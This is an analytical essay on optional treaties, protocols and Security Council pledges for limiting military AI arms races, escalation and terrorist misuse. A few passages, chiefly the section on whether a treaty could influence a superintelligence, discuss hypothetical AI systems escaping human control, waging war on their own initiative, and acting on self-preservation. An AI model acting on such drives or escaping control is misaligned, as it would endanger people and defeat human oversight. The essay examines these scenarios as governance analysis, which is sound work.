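# Optional treaty arrangements for limiting military AI arms races, escalation and terrorist misuse

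## What an optional arrangement is and which dangers it is meant to limit

An optional arrangement is an international arrangement that lets a state choose whether to join and, often, which obligations to accept. Governments have long used such arrangements in the laws of war, human rights and environmental protection. Some now propose them for military AI, a broad term for software that sorts intelligence, suggests targets, advises commanders or controls weapons. Diplomats have argued for more than a decade about one part of that field, autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Since 2023 they have also paid growing attention to military AI in general (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). The proposed arrangements are meant to limit three dangers: states could race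 each other to use these systems, the systems could turn a crisis into a war, and terrorists could get hold of them.

### The race, the crisis and the armed group

States adopt military AI partly because their rivals do. Political scientists call this pattern the security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950. When one state arms to protect itself, its neighbours cannot be sure its aims are purely defensive, so they arm too, and the first state ends up poorer and no safer. This can happen even if no state wants war. Two governments might each prefer that neither let software choose targets, but each would still have a reason to allow it, because the worst position for either is to be the only one that held back.

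The US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy on 9 January under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". In the memorandum, which Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told commanders that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning systems that do not quite do what their operators intend. The magazine links this urgency to adversaries who are bringing AI into their own forces. The memorandum fits the theory only loosely, since a government that seeks dominance wants more than to keep up, but it would give a rival little reason to slow down.

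States usually compete in military technology without any arms control, formal or informal, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a review by the Washington think tank CNAS of attempts at restraint since antiquity. Arms control needs trust, and the rivals that most need arms control trust each other least. The study attributes wartime restraint to reciprocity: armies fear that the enemy will reply in kind, and this weighs more with them than international disapproval. An arrangement that any state may decline therefore has to give its members some reason to expect restraint from those they are worried about.

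Military AI can raise the danger of escalation by leaving people less time to check a warning. When software flags a threat within seconds, a commander who knows that the other side has similar software feels less able to wait for a second look. If the flag was wrong, the people under attack cannot tell whether the attack was a mistake, and they have only minutes to respond. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that US forces used one such tool, the Maven Smart System, to help identify targets in Iran during the US-Israeli airstrikes of February to April 2026. At an informal UN exchange in Geneva that June, many participants warned that such systems leave less time for informed human judgment and magnify the effect of errors. Two governments chose to carry out the Iran strikes, so the strikes illustrate the speed of these systems but not accidental escalation.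 An accidental war started this way is still a forecast, though one that officials take seriously. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, told reporters in October that the margin for human judgment was narrowing even in the nuclear domain (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026).

Geiss also said that armed groups already use AI to plan operations, carry them out and manage their supplies. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that capabilities ranging from intelligence gathering to target selection are within reach of both states and armed groups. Neither man named a group or gave a figure in these accounts, so it is hard to say how far the practice has gone. A non-state actor, meaning a person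 or group that does not act under the lawful authority of a state, does not sign treaties. States can only promise to police their own territory and exports, and one state's failure to do so can undermine the efforts of many others.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. A political declaration is a published statement of intent that states endorse but that does not legally bind them. Some understandings are even looser. For example, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

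A good example of a formal treaty is the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW). It dates from 1980 and has 128 parties, and states have held most of their discussions on autonomous weapons under it.

Joining usually takes two steps, signing and later ratifying. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a guide for governments, explains that a signature of the usual kind does not oblige a state to carry out the treaty, only to avoid acts that would defeat its object and purpose in the meantime. A state consents to the treaty's obligations when its government deposits a formal document of ratification with the treaty's custodian, which for the CCW is the UN Secretary-General. A vote in the national parliament is not enough by itself. There is generally no deadline for ratifying. Afghanistan signed the CCW in April 1981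 and ratified it in August 2017. Egypt and Viet Nam signed on the same day as Afghanistan, and the United Nations status list shows no ratification by either. A state that never signed can accede, which has the same legal effect as ratification but takes a single step, as Singapore did in 2023.

A state that consents to a treaty takes on its duties only once the treaty has entered into force, on terms set by its drafters. The CCW entered into force on 2 December 1983, six months after the twentieth state had joined. Such a threshold is called a minimum participation clause, and its effect depends heavily on how it is written. Any twenty states could bring the CCW into force, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by forty-four named states and has never entered into force.

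A state may also join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of particular provisions for that state. The Vienna Convention permits this unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. When the United States accepted the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons in 2009, for example, it reserved the right to use such weapons against military targets among civilians where it judged that they would do less harm than the alternatives. At least ten European states objected. Germany complained that the reservation would leave a military commander to decide whether the rule applied at all.

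The objections changed less than one might expect, because Germany, France and Austria all let the protocol take effect between themselves and the United States. Under the United Nations convention on treaties, the disputed provisions then do not apply between each of them and the United States to the extent of the reservation, which is close to what the United States wanted. Finland tried to avoid this result by declaring that the reservation had no legal effect between it and the United States. A state that has accepted a protocol may therefore still have rejected some of its provisions.

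A treaty creates no duties for a state outside it unless that state accepts them in writing. The main exception is custom. When states generally follow a rule and regard it as law, the rule can bind countries that never joined the treaty it came from. The United States, for example, has not ratified the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties but treats much of it as customary law. Custom offers little help with a new technology on which states have not settled their practice. The freedom to stay outside a treaty is a problem for anyone trying to stop an arms race, because twenty states can give up a weapon while a twenty-first, perhaps the one they fear, remains free to build it.

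### What an arrangement can leave open

Nearly every treaty lets a state decide whether to join. Optional arrangements often also let it choose which duties to accept, how long to stay, or both. A treaty can allow wide freedom in one of these choices while restricting another.

Under the Vienna Convention, a state can consent to be bound by part of a treaty only if the treaty permits it or the other parties agree. Drafters commonly permit it through an optional protocol, a separate set of obligations that is attached to the treaty but binds only the states that accept it. In a framework convention, they set aims and institutions first and leave specific duties to later protocols.

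If a treaty has no provision on leaving, a party may withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must give twelve months' notice. If one party commits a material breach of a treaty whose observance by each is vital to all, any other party may suspend its own performance. Arms limits are the obvious example, because a state that keeps to them while its rival cheats is worse off than if it had never signed.

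The CCW allows some choice on all these points. Under its text, the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), any state may join if it accepts at least two of the attached protocols. It may decline the others or accept them later. The original three protocols cover weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. Two more, on blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war, have since been added, according to a joining kit from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). States can therefore choose among twenty-six combinations of protocols, not counting reservations or the amended version of the mines protocol. The United States ratified in 1995 with the first two protocols, the minimum number allowed, and accepted the third fourteen years later.

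A treaty whose members can accept different protocols needs a rule for wars in which the parties have not all accepted the same ones. Under the CCW, states that have accepted a protocol remain bound by it towards one another, even if another party to the conflict has not accepted it. An outside state can come under the same rules by accepting and applying them in that conflict and notifying the treaty's custodian. The members must then follow the rules towards it too.

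A state must give a year's notice to leave the convention, and it may drop a single protocol while keeping the others. If it is at war when the year ends, its obligations continue until the war is over. A government therefore cannot drop a rule as soon as the rule becomes inconvenient, unless it gave notice a year earlier. The convention lacks verification, a way for parties to check that the others comply. When China signed, it complained that this omission weakened the treaty's binding force.

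Any party to the CCW may propose a further protocol on a kind of weapon that the existing ones do not cover, and a majority of the parties, if it numbers at least eighteen, can have a conference called to consider it. In 2023 Argentina, the Philippines and twelve other states submitted a draft Protocol VI on autonomous weapon systems, which Bruun and colleagues list among the working papers before the CCW's expert group. If adopted, such a protocol would enter into force after twenty states accepted it and would bind only the states that did so.

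People often describe treaties like the CCW as open-ended, which can mean either that a treaty has no fixed end date or that any state may join. Neither meaning implies that members may choose their duties. The CCW is open-ended in both senses. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no fixed end date, but its only members were the United States and the Soviet Union. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was open to every state but had an initial term of twenty-five years, which its parties extended indefinitely in 1995.

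### The Security Council

Because armed groups cannot join treaties and some states will not, several proposals would use the UN Security Council. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members elected by the General Assembly for two-year terms. A resolution on anything beyond procedure needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it, but not by abstaining. Many resolutions only recommend or encourage, so a voluntary pledge that the Council endorsed in this way would remain voluntary. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, however, once the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can decide on measures ranging from sanctions to military force. All UN members must carry out these decisions, including those not on the Council. The Council used Chapter VII in 2004 for Resolution 1540, which obliges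 all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. A paragraph in a resolution normally creates a duty if it uses "decides", but not if it only uses "calls upon". States cannot choose whether to join a binding decision, which of its duties to accept or when to leave, although any permanent member can veto it before it is adopted.

### Where the disagreement lies

Governments are far from agreeing on which of these instruments to use. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 CCW parties that were ready to negotiate a new instrument on autonomous weapons, though their statement left open whether it should be legally binding. Bruun and colleagues report that other states replied that existing law was sufficient. The expert group that heard both sides could act only by consensus, and its mandate ended in 2026, the year of the November CCW conference. At the Geneva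 exchange in June, suggestions ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Klare describes Russia's representative as adamantly opposed to anything binding, and the United States did not attend. Guterres has repeatedly called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.

Supporters of treaties with optional protocols want willing states to begin now, each accepting the duties it can, in the hope that others will follow. Supporters of voluntary pledges want states to promise not to use AI for a named purpose, such as deciding to launch nuclear weapons, and want the Security Council to endorse these promises, which are called negative AI assurances. A narrower proposal is for the Council to use Chapter VII of the UN Charter to require every state to keep AI weapons from terrorists. Critics of voluntary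 schemes think only binding rules that cover every major power will work, because a power that stays out can keep the arms race going for everyone else. Others want no treaty at all, either because they think existing law is enough or because they expect restraint to give rivals an advantage.

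## The case for treaties with optional protocols

A government that refuses to give up autonomous weapons might still agree to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, or to supervise what private laboratories build. To allow such partial agreements, some supporters of optional protocols would add AI to a general treaty against war. Others would write a framework convention for AI alone and leave military use to one of its protocols.

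### A peace treaty with five protocols

*Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Draper, 2020) proposes a general peace treaty as protection against artificial superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than people. A state might use such a system to dominate the world by force, or the system might go to war on its own initiative. Draper doubts that technical safeguards will be enough without measures that also apply to governments, because even if programmers built a system to serve everyone, political leaders could have its goals rewritten to serve one country. A system with corrupted goals might later turn on the state that owned it.

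The core of the treaty would commit a state to lasting peace everywhere, measured by a gradual fall in deaths from armed conflict. Draper describes this part as largely symbolic and unenforceable. The specific duties are in five optional protocols, but a state has to accept at least one of them to join.

| Protocol | What a state undertakes | How the UN or other states would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
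| 1 | Not to declare or wage nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber war, including war enhanced by superintelligent AI | Sanctions, then armed action by the UN or with its approval |
| 2 | Not to declare or wage conventional war against another state, and to take complaints to the UN | Sanctions, then armed action by the UN or with its approval |
| 3 | Not to declare that a state of war exists with another state, and to take complaints to the UN | Possibly sanctions, but no armed action |
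| 4 | To end its existing international conflicts by negotiated peace treaty | Possibly sanctions, but no armed action |
| 5 | To end its existing internal conflicts by negotiated peace treaty | Possibly sanctions, but no armed action |

The treaty would enter into force once forty UN members had ratified it, the same number as for the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines. Draper concedes that "universal" and "global" are aspirations. The low threshold and the wide choice are meant to build momentum, on the theory that states with different views of war and peace can all find something to sign.

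A state could pick any of thirty-one combinations of protocols, which vary greatly in how much they demand. The least demanding option is to promise only not to declare war, because governments had mostly stopped doing so anyway. When Draper wrote, the last two major declarations of a state of war were between Russia and Georgia in 2008 and between Sudan and South Sudan in 2012. A state that accepted only this protocol would be a full member but could still fight undeclared wars.

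The threshold has a similar weakness. Draper cites estimates that between 26 and 36 states have no military forces. If the higher figure is right, those states and four others could bring the treaty into force without any state that has a significant army. Such a treaty might still have moral weight, but it would restrain hardly anyone building AI weapons.

Enforcement would not change much either. Draper describes sanctions and UN-approved force as the status quo. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can already veto such action against itself. All five have nuclear weapons, and the United States and China lead in AI.

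Draper answers the charge that the proposal is too weak by presenting it as a gradual improvement on a world in which most states are already at peace. Adapting a remark that a US Senate committee made about the Geneva Conventions in 1955, Draper says the work would have been worth it even if the treaty made war only ten percent less vicious for its victims. Draper also argues that states would signal peaceful intentions by accepting more protocols. That could matter if a nuclear power feared that a rival was about to build a superintelligent system and considered striking first. The value of the signal would depend on which protocols the rival had accepted. A frightened government would learn almost nothing from a promise to stop declaring war but might learn a good deal from a promise to give up cyber attack, if it could check that the rival was complying.

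Draper hoped to use a breakthrough in fusion energy, expected between 2025 and 2035, to launch the treaty. The model was the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. Draper acknowledges that the plan failed. Draper also writes that the proposed treaty "cannot cope with non-state actors", so it does not cover terrorism.

### The published version and its separate ban on AI weapons

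In 2022, Elias Carayannis and Draper published a revised treaty that made most of the previously optional commitments conditions of membership. A state that joined would have to renounce all war against other states, above all nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber war, including war waged with AI. It would also have to teach the treaty in its peace education. The treaty would still enter into force after forty ratifications.

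One optional protocol remained, under which a state would agree to end internal armed conflicts through arbitration by a peace commission, possibly the UN's own Peacebuilding Commission. The Peace Treaty Initiative is now working on the same problem separately from Draper's treaty. Its *Convention for the Support, Protection and Acceleration of Conflict Prevention and Resolution* (2026) is a set of draft articles that would use incentives to encourage negotiation and mediation in internal conflicts. The draft draws on more than five years of legal research and interviews, and on consultations in 2021 and 2022 with UN members and mediators about an earlier text. If this effort succeeds, the revised peace treaty's only optional protocol will be less necessary.

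After the revision, a state could no longer join by giving up declarations of war alone. It would still mostly be repeating a promise it has already made, since Article 2 of the UN Charter prohibits the use of force against other states. Carayannis and Draper would also rely on Article 2 for enforcement, but the Charter's means of enforcement are in Chapter VII, where the veto applies. The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 also renounced war as an instrument of national policy, but Germany, Italy and Japan, which were among its original signatories, later started wars.

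A separate agreement, the Cyberweapons and AI Convention, contains the new restraint on AI. Its fifteen articles are modelled on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Parties would promise never to develop, hold or acquire "cyberweapons, including AI cyberweapons" or "AGI or artificial superintelligence weapons". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches or exceeds human ability across most tasks.

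This ban leaves key terms undefined. It gives no test for when a program becomes a cyberweapon, although a program that finds holes in a network can help the network's owner close them as easily as it can help an intruder get in. It also does not specify how capable a system must be to count as AGI, or what would make an AGI a weapon. The same general-purpose model might schedule an army's fuel deliveries and plan a strike without any change to its code. If the ban applies only to planning strikes, a state could lawfully build the model and decide later how to use it, but if it applies to the model itself, the convention would prohibit much civilian research.

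The Biological Weapons Convention deals with this difficulty by prohibiting biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine. A similar rule for AI would have to define how much of a general ability is more than peaceful work requires, and an ability can't be weighed as anthrax can. Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026), in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, questioned thirteen experts over successive rounds and recommended strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. They also warn that existing rules are falling behind as biological work moves into computer code, which is easier to copy and harder to track than a pathogen. A convention on AI would face the same problem from the start.

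The ban also does not cover the systems that states are arguing about now. Drones that pick out and attack vehicles, and software that recommends targets to commanders, are not cyberweapons and are far from AGI. A state could join the convention, comply with it fully and continue an arms race with its neighbours in autonomous weapons.

### Why a great power might join

Draper's explanation of why a great power would sign comes from the history of the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in war. In *Conforming Instrumentalists*, Mantilla (2017) asked why the United States and Britain joined them. Scholars had several explanations for such decisions. Realists held that states sign when it suits them and ignore the rules when they become burdensome. Rational institutionalists agreed that states follow their interests, but thought that treaties make governments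 more predictable to one another and so make long-term restraint worthwhile. Constructivists gave more weight to values and to a government's wish to look respectable to its peers.

The archives of the two governments supported the view that they joined partly out of interest and partly under social pressure, a mixture Mantilla calls conforming instrumentalism. According to Draper's summary, signs of social pressure appeared throughout the files, and hard calculation prevailed only on especially demanding provisions. American officials thought about "the court of public opinion", and did not assume that another state's breach would free the United States to respond in kind. British officials felt that a civilised state should lead. The United States also wanted to ratify before the Soviet Union to deny it a propaganda victory, but the Soviet Union ratified in 1954, a year before the United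 States.

The argument over civil wars shows how strong the pressure could be. Britain and France, which had colonial empires to hold, resisted rules that might protect rebels. The Soviet Union and its allies demanded such rules and scorned both countries. According to a post on the talks by the Lauterpacht Centre for International Law (2020) at Cambridge, the British and French governments clearly saw that the Soviet position was hypocritical, but they were isolated and embarrassed, and they eventually gave way without really changing their minds. The result was Common Article 3, which sets minimum standards of treatment in internal conflicts.

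This is useful evidence for Draper, because it shows that powerful states sometimes accept rules they dislike to avoid looking bad. Mantilla thought the Cold War probably increased the pressure to conform, since each bloc wanted to appear more humane than the other. The current rivalry between Washington and Beijing therefore does not count against the evidence, and the same kind of competition might help a treaty on AI.

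The comparison is weaker when we consider what states gave up in 1949. A government that treats enemy prisoners decently loses little military strength and gains some protection for its own captured soldiers, whereas giving up an AI weapon means losing a capability, and the loss is greatest if a rival keeps one. A ban on AI weapons would therefore be the kind of demanding provision on which, according to Mantilla, officials went back to hard calculation.

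Optional protocols might even weaken the social pressure. In 1949 Britain and France could not easily join the conventions and leave out the part on civil wars. If the rules on civil wars had been an optional protocol, both might have declined it, signed the rest and kept their reputations largely intact. Draper's design relies on governments caring about their reputations, but a state that can earn approval by accepting the easiest protocol has less reason to accept a hard one.

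Governments that join a treaty may also fail to comply with it. Mantilla explains why two governments joined, but a later government facing a war may see things differently. France ratified the Geneva Conventions in 1951, but when it fought in Algeria from 1954, it officially described the fighting as an operation to maintain order. The evidence also covers only two democracies and one set of treaties shortly after a world war, so it does not show how Russia or China would respond to disapproval over software that foreigners cannot see.

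Recent conduct suggests that the pressure is still weak. The United States stayed away from the Geneva exchange in June 2026 and Russia opposed anything binding there, and neither seems to have suffered much for it. An accident that killed many people could change that. The delegates in 1949 had lived through the Second World War, but no comparable disaster has yet given states a shared reason to restrain military AI.

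### Whether a treaty could influence a superintelligent AI

Draper also argues that a peace treaty could restrain a superintelligent system directly. This claim needs separate treatment because the history of the Geneva Conventions offers almost no support for it.

The argument starts from AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that programmers should direct a superintelligence towards what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. A treaty that most states had ratified would then be evidence that humanity wants peace. If politicians ordered the system to start a war, it would have grounds to suspect that they had corrupted its purpose. It might also see itself as a member of the community that made the treaty, and not want that community to shun it or the state it served. Draper suggests inviting a young superintelligence to sign, as a token of goodwill. In 2022, Carayannis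 and Draper concluded that the treaty was probably the only social measure that could change such a system's calculations about a war for domination.

For the treaty to work in this way, the system must already care what people want. Draper accepts that a superintelligence need not share human values (the orthogonality thesis), and sees little hope if it views the world as a pure contest for power. A system that cares about people's wishes is the least likely to attack them, and it could learn without a treaty that most people dislike war. The treaty might make a difference to a system that cared somewhat about human wishes and was under orders to fight, but neither version of the proposal offers an experiment or other direct evidence that it would.

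The analogy with states is also weak. American and British officials worried about opinion because they needed the approval of voters, allies and colleagues. A superintelligent system might need nobody's approval. *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 paper on the gradual transfer of power to AI, describes self-preservation as the most fundamental drive, overriding all others, though it leaves open whether this holds for AI as surely as for living things. If it does hold for AI, such a system might keep the peace for fear of retaliation. The weapons of the states around it would then restrain it, whether or not those states had signed a treaty.

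The treaty would not be the only evidence available to such a system. The system could also infer from the history of the Kellogg-Briand Pact that governments are more willing to renounce war than to stop fighting. A treaty that states obeyed would be better evidence of what humanity wants, so the problem still depends on how governments behave.

### A framework convention for AI

Other proposals begin with AI rather than general peace. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by the legal researchers Villalobos and Maas, examines whether states should regulate AI through a framework convention. The usual alternative, which they call the piecemeal approach, is to write a separate, complete treaty for each problem. A framework convention sets broad duties that bind members immediately, even if those duties are vague. Members then negotiate protocols in a standing body, usually called a conference of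 the parties. Generally, only members of the convention may join its protocols.

The main attraction of optional protocols is that they let more countries join the same treaty. Villalobos and Maas fear that AI law will otherwise split in two. The United States and its allies might agree on safety rules that preserve their lead, while China organised a rival treaty for countries that felt excluded, with more emphasis on sharing the benefits. Both groups could probably accept a single convention with loosely worded duties and argue about the details within it. The drawback is that the duties everyone can accept at the start are usually the least demanding. Ambitious governments may go further, but others will do only what those duties require.

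Vague wording also trades substance for speed. It lets states conclude a convention quickly and postpone detailed rules until they understand the technology better. Waiting has some merit for AI, since large treaties are very hard to amend and a bad definition from 2026 might still be law in 2050. But the delay can be very long. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after the UN climate convention did, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after. The two main protocols to the Convention on Biological Diversity took ten and twenty-one years.

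The ozone treaties are the great exception. The Montreal Protocol entered into force only about four months after its parent treaty, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, so the two-step method is not inherently slow. Villalobos and Maas nevertheless take seriously the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück's warning that states that have to settle for a framework are probably already deadlocked, and will face the same deadlock when they negotiate the protocols.

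Villalobos and Maas would therefore combine the two methods. Their hybrid convention would cover AI broadly but set detailed, immediate obligations where states already agree, including bans on some highly dangerous systems. It would name the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. Either an international institution would check compliance from the start, or the convention would begin with basic checks for the conference of the parties to expand. Members that complied could gain access to markets or to the benefits of AI, much as the nuclear non-proliferation regime offers peaceful nuclear technology to states that forgo nuclear weapons.

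This is a sensible repair for AI in general, but it is less convincing for military AI, because the agreement on which the detailed obligations would rest is mostly missing. States seem to find it easiest to agree about AI when they leave out its military uses. Villalobos and Maas point to UN General Assembly resolutions that call for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but the March 2024 resolution that made the phrase familiar covers only non-military AI. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, exempts national defence.

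The incentives have the same limitation. Access to advanced AI might persuade a country that has none, but the United States and China would be the ones granting it. The nuclear bargain similarly gave many states a reason not to acquire nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers kept theirs.

Villalobos and Maas classify framework conventions as law-making treaties, under which each state must meet its obligations whatever the others do. That suits rules on consumer safety or pollution, where a state's own citizens benefit when it complies, but it fits arms control badly. A military protocol would therefore need its own terms for suspending obligations after a rival's breach.

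### The proposal from CIGI

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, is the fullest outline of such a convention. It proposes that states first agree on a broad aim, "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI for all humanity, and set up a conference of the parties. They would then negotiate and sign each protocol separately. The paper suggests nine subjects for protocols, including access to AI tools, the concentration of power and the military use of AI, which it covers in a single line.

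Most of the detail is in a protocol on global public safety and security risks, which would cover the misuse of powerful AI to cause mass harm, for example by designing a pathogen, and systems that escape human control. Members would promise not to allow any AI system under their effective control that posed an unacceptable risk to the world, unless the international community had authorised it. They would enforce common standards on developers and the companies that supply computing power, and let inspectors monitor relevant facilities.

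Restrictions would tighten as the danger increased. AI with negligible global risk would need no international rules. AI with manageable risk would need a licence, which national authorities could issue under common standards. AI with a higher but still tolerable risk could exist only in a joint international laboratory, so that companies and countries would not cut corners on safety to beat each other. States would prohibit anything more dangerous until someone found a way to make it safe. As an example of such limits in other industries, Cass-Beggs and colleagues note that operators of nuclear plants typically have to keep the chance of severe core damage below one in ten thousand a year. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for an AI system, and under the proposal regulators would rely on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates.

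Five institutions would run the scheme. A political council would set the risk thresholds and decide on sanctions, with advice from a scientific commission. An agency would write standards and monitor compliance, the joint laboratory would build the most powerful permitted systems, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. This is much more structured than a menu of optional commitments. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would make membership optional at first so that a core group could begin, but they want the protocol to apply to every country eventually, because one country's dangerous system could harm all the others. In Draper's first treaty, by contrast, the freedom to choose was meant to be permanent.

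They acknowledge several obstacles. Rivalry between states makes AI development more secretive and more tolerant of risk. When they wrote, methods for detecting large training runs, which use great amounts of computing power to build a model, needed much more research, and it was unclear how to persuade states to join institutions that would limit their own technology. Their main reasons for optimism were a shared interest in avoiding catastrophe and some signs that the United States and China both wanted to keep autonomous weapons under human oversight and out of nuclear systems.

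The safety protocol could affect armed forces even without a military protocol, since a ministry of defence that wanted a model above the licensing limit would have to let the joint laboratory develop it. A major power would probably demand an exemption for national defence, as members of the Council of Europe did. With that exemption, the protocol would do little to limit a race between armies, but it might still help keep dangerous models away from terrorists, because licensed companies would have to protect their models from theft.

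### What three states might accept

Suppose three states read these proposals: a nuclear power with advanced military AI, a small state without an army, and a medium-sized state in the third year of a war with its neighbour.

The states begin with Draper's treaty of 2020. The small state accepts all five protocols, since it has no weapons to give up and no wars to end. The nuclear power rejects the protocol on nuclear and cyber war because it deters attack by threatening nuclear retaliation, and the protocol as Draper describes it has no exception for retaliation. It accepts the protocol against declaring war because it gives up nothing by doing so. The United States, for example, last declared war in 1942. The state at war can accept that protocol too if it calls its invasion a special military operation, as Russia did in 2022. Whether it also promises to negotiate a peace will depend on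 how the war is going. If it holds territory it hopes to keep, it may welcome talks that would freeze the front line, and its neighbour may refuse them for the same reason.

All three states are now members, and none has given up a weapon. The treaty restrains AI only in the small state, which had no military AI to begin with. Under the 2022 version, the small state joins again, but the state at war cannot honestly join until it stops fighting. The nuclear power joins, if at all, with a reservation for self-defence, and it stays out of the Cyberweapons and AI Convention because its intelligence services use the tools the convention prohibits.

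A framework convention works better if its protocols are narrow. CIGI's outline leaves the military protocol blank, so suppose negotiators write two: one keeps AI from deciding on a nuclear launch, and the other bans autonomous weapons that attack people. A small state signs both. A nuclear power signs the one on nuclear launch because its generals don't want a machine to make that decision either. A state at war signs it too, and gives up nothing because it has no nuclear weapons. Both the nuclear power and the state at war refuse the ban on autonomous weapons. The state at war has a pressing reason to refuse, because enemy jamming cuts the radio links to its drones and it wants them to find their targets alone.

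The protocol on nuclear launch would lower the danger of escalation somewhat, particularly if the nuclear power's rivals also signed. It would not prevent software from giving a false warning to the people who decide whether to launch. States that had autonomous weapons would also continue their arms race. *Global, selective, or both?* discusses when selective cooperation is enough and concludes that only global agreements help against such races.

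The three states would split differently over CIGI's safety protocol. The nuclear power might accept licences for its companies, which would make it harder for terrorists to obtain dangerous models, but be unwilling to hand its most powerful systems to a laboratory that its rivals helped to run. The state at war might join to gain access to technology it could not develop itself. If cheap electricity had attracted foreign data centres to the small state, this protocol would give it substantial work, because it would have to supervise the AI training done there.

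Drafters could try to get more out of the same three states by requiring every member to accept the ban on autonomous weapons. In this example, the nuclear power and the state at war would then not join, and the protocol on nuclear launch would no longer cover the nuclear power, the only one of the three it could restrain.

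## The case for voluntary pledges endorsed by the Security Council

A protocol on nuclear launch would have to wait for a treaty, and states could spend years just agreeing where to negotiate one. Simon Cleobury thinks the nuclear powers could make much the same promise sooner by announcing it. Cleobury was Britain's deputy disarmament ambassador from 2017 to 2023 and then headed arms control work at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Under his proposal in *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI* (2023), each state would declare what it will never let AI do, and the Security Council would endorse the declarations.

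### From national pledge to Council resolution

Cleobury calls such a promise a negative AI assurance. The name comes from nuclear diplomacy, in which a positive assurance is a promise to help a state that comes under nuclear attack or threat, and a negative assurance is a promise not to use nuclear weapons against it. The plan has four steps:

1. Each permanent member of the Council declares that it will never use AI in the command, control and communications of its nuclear weapons.
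2. The Council adopts a resolution endorsing these declarations.
3. The resolution calls on the nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty to make similar declarations.
4. The resolution also calls on all states to declare that they will never use AI in deciding to use force, and will always keep humans responsible for such decisions.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Cleobury expects these four to be harder to persuade than the permanent members. Israel has never officially acknowledged having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly make promises about how it controls them.

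The first pledge covers much more than the decision to launch. It would keep AI out of all nuclear command, control and communications, which include the satellites and radars that warn of an attack, the networks that carry reports and orders, and the procedures by which a leader orders a launch. A state that kept this pledge could not use AI to sort satellite images of missile sites, as the US military wants to do. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help commanders take in information faster, but that it must never make the decision for them. Every nuclear power that has made a pledge so far takes roughly this position. A pledge limited to the launch decision would be easier to obtain, but it would leave the danger of a false warning in place.

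The last step is similarly ambiguous because it combines two promises, one much stronger than the other. A state that promised never to use AI in deciding to use force would have to give up software that recommends targets, such as the Maven system that US forces used in Iran. If it promised only to keep humans responsible, it could go on using such software, provided an officer answered for each strike. Governments have already accepted the weaker promise. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control – How and Where to Have the Discussion* (2023), an earlier paper by Cleobury, notes that the talks on autonomous weapons under the CCW produced eleven guiding principles, including human responsibility for decisions.

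### What resolutions 984 and 1887 did

The model for such pledges is a set of promises that the Council's five permanent members made in April 1995. Each issued a national statement about when it would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China promised never to do so. The United States, Russia, Britain and France promised the same, except in the case of a state that attacked them or their allies in association with a nuclear power. On 11 April the Council adopted Resolution 984, taking note of the five statements "with appreciation". In Resolution 1887, adopted in 2009 at a meeting that President Obama chaired, the Council recalled the statements and affirmed that they strengthened the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

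Cleobury argues that a similar resolution on AI would supply "some level of legally binding commitment", but concedes that states can ignore the Council and that being called on to do something is weaker than agreeing to do it. Even with those concessions, the claim seems too strong, since a pledge that the Council merely endorses remains voluntary. The Council could instead order every state to keep AI out of nuclear command, but the permanent members would then be voting to bind themselves, which they did not do in 1995. Many non-nuclear states still want a treaty on security assurances, which they would hardly need if Resolution 984 had already given them a legal guarantee.

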